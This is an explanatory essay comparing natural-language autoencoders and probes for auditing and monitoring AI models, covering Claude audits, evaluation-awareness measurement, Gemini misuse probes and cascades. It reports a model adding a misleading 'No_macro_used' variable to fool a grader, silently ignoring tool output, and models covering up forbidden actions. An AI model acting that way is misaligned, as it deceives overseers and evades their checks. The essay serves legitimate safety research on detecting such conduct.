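Verification also changes the earlier comparison between one NLA and many probes. Before verification costs, the NLA broke even with the probes at 7 properties, for 100 transcripts and with a model reading the descriptions. Adding \$50 of new labels to each probe and interventions on 20 NLA claims raises the break-even point only to 8. It rises to 26 with 200 interventions, and to 48 if people check every claim about the text in all 5,000 descriptions. An NLA can still be good value if the auditor uses it to find a few promising leads and checks only those.

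How much checking an explanation needs depends on how it will be used. Šekrst and Geld suggest that a known error rate may be enough when researchers use a description only to decide where to look, but that a claim should pass an intervention test before it is included in an audit's findings. They also point out that verification is hardest for hidden goals and strategic deception, where auditors need it most. Researchers know the right answer for a model they have trained to deceive, but not for a production model. Steering can show that a suspicious state affects a production model's behaviour without settling which of several explanations of that state is correct.

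## What laboratories use in audits and live monitoring

Before a model's release, auditors study a limited number of transcripts closely, so they can use a lot of compute on each one. They often don't know what is wrong when they start. A live monitor has to check every request, usually for a few dangers the laboratory named in advance. Anthropic has used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, while Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini.

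### Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The Russian replies mentioned earlier were one of five language switches that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined in Opus 4.6. In the other four, the model answered in Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The researchers counted how often the NLA's descriptions named each language. The language of the coming reply appeared persistently well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Without the counts for other languages, the result could have come from an AV that often mentions foreign languages regardless of the reply.

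The Russian prompt contained the word "vodka", which might have cued the model to answer in Russian. But the descriptions referred to Russian before that word, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Because little in the prompt explained the Russian answer, they suspected the training data, and later found the faulty examples.

This investigation avoided most of the checking described in the last section. The investigators used the NLA only to decide where to look and found the proof in the training data, so errors of detail in the descriptions hardly mattered. The compute probably cost little too. If the five transcripts had 2,000 tokens each, describing every token with a Gemma-sized AV would cost about \$6 at the prices assumed earlier. Opus 4.6 may cost far more to run, but even a hundred times as much, about \$600, would be little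 to spend on investigating a fault in a flagship model.

In a second case, automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one example, the user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that stored answer.

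Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this account of where 491 came from with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. The graphs support the account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question, and the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive anyone. This conclusion is less secure, because an AV can omit something the activation contains.

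In the Mythos Preview audit, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it, although nothing in the model's written output indicated this. Anyone who read the script would have found the variable suspicious, so the NLA mainly contributed a claim about motive, which a good reconstruction score can't confirm.

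### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

A model that behaves well because it recognises a safety test may behave differently in real use. Laboratories can search its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model might represent that it is being tested without writing this down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the Opus 4.6 NLA to look for this unwritten evaluation awareness.

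The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and generated a description for each token. If a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions, they counted the model as aware of being tested in that transcript. They applied this method to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and, for comparison, several sets of ordinary transcripts. Anthropic gives some of the resulting percentages in its announcement.

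| Transcripts | Share with NLA-measured awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Internal Claude Code sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

NLA-measured awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced any suspicion. Written awareness exceeded 5 per cent on only one evaluation, a blackmail test.

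The researchers chose 5 per cent because it is just above the rate for Claude Code, which they treated as approximate background noise. That rate comes from two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5 and 14 per cent. The results for SWE-bench Verified are well above this range, but an evaluation that scored 6 or 7 per cent may not differ from ordinary use.

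Two experiments give better reason to believe the measurements. In one, the researchers took the difference between the model's activations on matched prompts with and without a statement that it was being tested, then steered the model with that difference. Steering towards awareness of being tested raised the NLA's measurements on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered them. In the other, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the analysis in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

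These results show that the measurements move in the right direction, but the percentages depend on the sampling budget. Suppose that each description had the same small, independent chance of a false alarm, and that 4 per cent of transcripts counted as aware with 50 descriptions each. With 500 descriptions each, 34 per cent would count as aware, and with ten, less than 1 per cent would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and advise using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. A comparison between two laboratories or two years would also need the same number of tokens.

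An auditor could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, which takes a few tokens instead of 50 long descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and connect clues it hadn't connected at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that an AV has less opportunity to do either.

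They also acknowledge that a linear probe might meet the same requirements. The comparison would be easy because their steering vectors are already differences of activations between testing and control prompts, much like the directions that outperformed an activation oracle in Balasubramanian and Feizi's experiment. Laboratories could run such a probe on every token of every response. Until someone runs that test, the awareness results are good evidence that NLAs can detect the property, but they don't show that auditors need an NLA to detect it.

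### What fifty tokens can miss

In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. This is the scenario mentioned earlier, in which the NLA measured less awareness than the model expressed in writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the low measurement mostly to sampling, since the written suspicion was only a short passage.

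If the relevant passage makes up a fraction $q$ of the response, the chance that none of $k$ random tokens falls inside it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-q)^k$$

Fifty samples miss a 60-token passage in a 3,000-token response 36 per cent of the time. They miss a 20-token passage 72 per cent of the time, and reducing that to 5 per cent would take about 450 samples, at nine times the running cost.

Describing all 3,000 tokens would cost about \$1.70 per transcript for a Gemma-sized model, compared with 3 cents for 50 tokens. That is affordable for one worrying transcript. But for 50 transcripts from each of 16 evaluations, describing every token would cost about \$1,350, compared with \$22 for 50 tokens per transcript. Each additional steering strength or rewritten prompt would require another round of descriptions, and using a frontier model would multiply all these costs. A probe can score the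 entire response for almost nothing.

But more samples might not have been enough, because descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it either. Perhaps the AV used its limited space for details that helped reconstruction more, or perhaps the layer it reads no longer held the suspicion clearly at those tokens. Extra compute would fix a sampling problem, but neither of these. The researchers could have told these explanations apart with little compute by describing every token of the suspicious passages several times, since the written text shows where those passages are.

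An auditor should count suspicion that the model expresses in writing as well as the NLA's findings. Searching the text takes almost no compute, and on this evaluation it found more than the NLA did.

### Probes on Gemini traffic

The cost difference is much larger in live monitoring. A laboratory can have a language model read every request and decide whether it is harmful, but this could double the cost of serving a model if the monitor is about as capable as that model. A probe adds much less to the cost because it uses activations that the model has already computed.

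*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate security work looks very similar to them, and ordinary programming requests look somewhat similar. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes based on this work in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

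The researchers compared their probes with Gemini models that received the prompt and an instruction to classify it.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Running cost compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash on every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best probes | Comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, better than Flash Lite | Less than 1/10,000 |
| Probe, with Flash for a few uncertain prompts | Lower error than Flash alone | About 1/50 |
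| Probe, with Flash for 8% of prompts | Lower error than the probe or a language model alone | About 1/12 |

The last cost is that of having Flash read 8 per cent of prompts. The error rate behind these comparisons combines missed attacks with false alarms, and gives the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests. This weighting makes sense for a product with many users, because if 100 of every million requests were attacks, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 10,000 harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues warn that the error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best monitors is less certain than the difference in cost.

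### Making a cheap probe work on long prompts

A probe that works on short test prompts can fail in production, where prompts may be very long. The simplest design gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose 50 tokens in a harmful request score 4 and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags the request. If the same 50 tokens appear in a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.98, and the probe misses the request.

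Training on long prompts would help, but Kramár and colleagues found that it raised the training cost more than tenfold for similar results, because so much data had to move through memory. For a model with activations as wide as Gemma-3-27B's, one layer's activations on a 100,000-token prompt take up more than a gigabyte. So they trained on short prompts and changed how the probe combines its scores.

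One of their designs, MultiMax, passes each activation through a small neural network to produce a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. It then compares that vector with several learned directions $v_h$, and keeps only the highest score for each direction:

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Adding thousands of irrelevant tokens no longer lowers the score. The design used in the main comparison takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest, so a single odd token should be less likely to set off the alarm.

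Kramár and colleagues credit Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic with an earlier probe for the same problem. It keeps a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token, then takes the highest value the average reaches. Kramár and colleagues also cite that work, and a later paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, as evidence that probes are a cost-effective way to detect misuse.

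Because probes take little compute to train, researchers can try many versions. The Gemini team trained probes from many random starting points and found that picking the best on validation data also improved results on the test data. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated system that writes and tests programs, to search for new designs, and one outperformed the earlier designs. Training a single NLA takes 576 GPU-hours, so researchers are unlikely to train a hundred and choose the best.

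The probes depend on varied training data as well as a good design. Prompts unlike that data, including some multi-turn conversations, remain harder to classify. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. They expect a laboratory to combine probes with other safeguards, such as measures against individual users.

### How a cascade divides the work

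A cascade runs a check that uses little compute on every input, and a second check that uses more compute on the cases the first leaves uncertain. The Gemini cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as harmless and those that score above the upper one as attacks. A language model reads only the prompts in between.

If a probe costs $c_p$ per prompt, the language model costs $c_m$, and a share $r$ of prompts falls between the thresholds, the average cost is

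$$C = c_p + r\,c_m$$

If a probe costs a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, and 2 per cent of prompts get inconclusive probe scores and go on to the language model, the probe accounts for only half a per cent of the total cost. Making it cheaper would save almost nothing. Spending more on the probe is worthwhile if fewer prompts then need the language model, which is a good reason to use designs more elaborate than a single linear layer.

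The cascade can be more accurate than the language model it relies on because the two make different mistakes. Suppose a language model misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks when it reads every prompt. In the cascade, the probe dismisses 50 of the attacks, flags 800, and passes 150 to the language model. If the language model misses a tenth of those, the cascade misses 65 attacks in total. If the uncertain prompts are harder than average and it misses three-tenths of them, the total is 95, and most of the advantage disappears.

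Running an NLA on every token is impractical, as the earlier estimates showed, but a cascade could run one only on transcripts that a probe has flagged. Suppose that the probe flags one transcript in 1,000, and that the NLA writes 500-token descriptions of 50 positions in each flagged transcript. If each transcript is 10,000 tokens long, the NLA would add only 0.25 per cent to the compute that the target uses to process all the transcripts.

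Such an NLA would process only the transcripts that the probe flagged. It might help an investigator understand an alarm, for example by suggesting why the model helped with a harmful request. But the NLA's main advantage is finding problems that nobody thought to train a probe for, and it would rarely receive a transcript with such a problem. A laboratory that wants both benefits could also run the NLA on a small random sample of unflagged transcripts. Sampling one in 1,000 would double the NLA's compute to 0.5 per cent of the target's.

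Researchers are also developing methods that take far less compute than an NLA and don't require them to name a property first. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses a linear map for each layer to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. To fit each map, researchers measure how small changes in an activation affect the model's later computation, and average the results over many tokens.

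Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, fits a separate map to each group and combines the maps using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. They present this result as preliminary.

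The finished lens is still one map per layer. For a model of Gemma-3-27B's width, applying a map takes about 58 million operations per activation, a thousandth of what the target model uses to process a token. Scoring every word in Gemma's large vocabulary afterwards would add about 5 per cent of the target model's operations per token. A laboratory could therefore run the lens on whole transcripts, but it would get ranked words rather than the sentences an NLA produces.

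### Why Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed direction

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. Over the previous year, it shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express in words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with some basic science.

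Written reasoning may be becoming less dependable as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes white-box monitoring more urgent.

In the earlier comparisons, methods that used only text often matched or beat trained explainers, but the models tested may have written down more of their reasoning than newer models do. If so, auditors will learn less from reading the text of newer models, and paying for access to the activations will make more sense. This argument applies to all white-box methods, including probes, so a decline in written reasoning doesn't by itself justify the cost of an NLA.

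Lindsey's other reason is the growing need for investigations. Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic then has to find out why and explain it publicly. These investigations cover few transcripts and ask a very open-ended question, so running cost matters much less than it does for a monitor. They are probably the best use for an NLA, as long as the investigators confirm its output by another method.

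Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to work on problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. They want researchers to measure progress on a proxy task, a test that stands in for the real problem. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team advises them to set a time limit and then check the result on a proxy task.

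The post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends what it calls method minimalism, which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and adding complexity "only once baselines have failed". The Gemini probes are a good example, and five of the probe paper's seven authors also signed the post. By this rule, a team should train an NLA only after simpler methods have failed on its problem. Training one would probably be justified in the language-switching case, because nobody knew which property to look for. To justify one for measuring evaluation awareness, a team would first need to compare it with a probe.

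The change also reflects doubts about whether full understanding is possible. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda argues for working on today's models, where researchers can test whether a method helps.

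Although the two laboratories favor different tools, both want results that help with current models. Anthropic has invested more in open-ended explainers, while DeepMind's best-documented success is a detector for one known danger. Anthropic hasn't abandoned SAEs either. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool and presents a project that trains them on averages over a whole turn of conversation.

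### The case for continuing with full decomposition

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to the pragmatic approach, arguing that the most important breakthroughs are almost impossible to justify in advance. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. This is a fair argument for funding some basic research, but it doesn't help a laboratory decide which basic research to fund or how much compute to give it.

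The forum post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more specific complaint that interpretability methods need access to a model's internals but compete with text-only methods that don't, so researchers keep whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it improves their understanding. The post gives NLAs as an example of a method that fails by both standards, because nobody can trace a description to part of an activation and the AV may itself produce the reasoning it is supposed to detect.

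Both criticisms of NLAs are correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because NLAs helped in the language-switching investigation and the Haiku 3.5 experiment. Even if the leads they produce are unreliable, NLAs can be worth paying for when those leads are easy to check.

Cammarata's claim that most neurons already have one main function has given supporters of full decomposition new hope. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on his findings, describes a hypothetical, near-perfect "brain scan" that runs whenever a model is in use and detects deception as it happens. It also quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who has suggested that much of what neural networks contain may be impossible to observe.

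Specialists were less excited than the public. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes people at OpenAI who called the work historic. He also quotes a summary of the debate, according to which interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought it was merely fine. Mowshowitz considers it an important update but rejects the idea that interpretability is nearly solved. His view seems reasonable, since preliminary audits of individual neurons don't yet show that anyone can use those neurons to detect deception, and no published study compares a neuron-based monitor with the Gemini probes.

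Goodfire, the company that published Cammarata's essay, may provide a practical test. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Two of them are Goodfire and Transluce, the laboratory behind Predictive Concept Decoders. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Anthropic considers NLAs too compute-intensive for monitoring training runs, so Goodfire will need methods that use very little compute per token, or a low-compute way to choose which tokens to analyse more closely.
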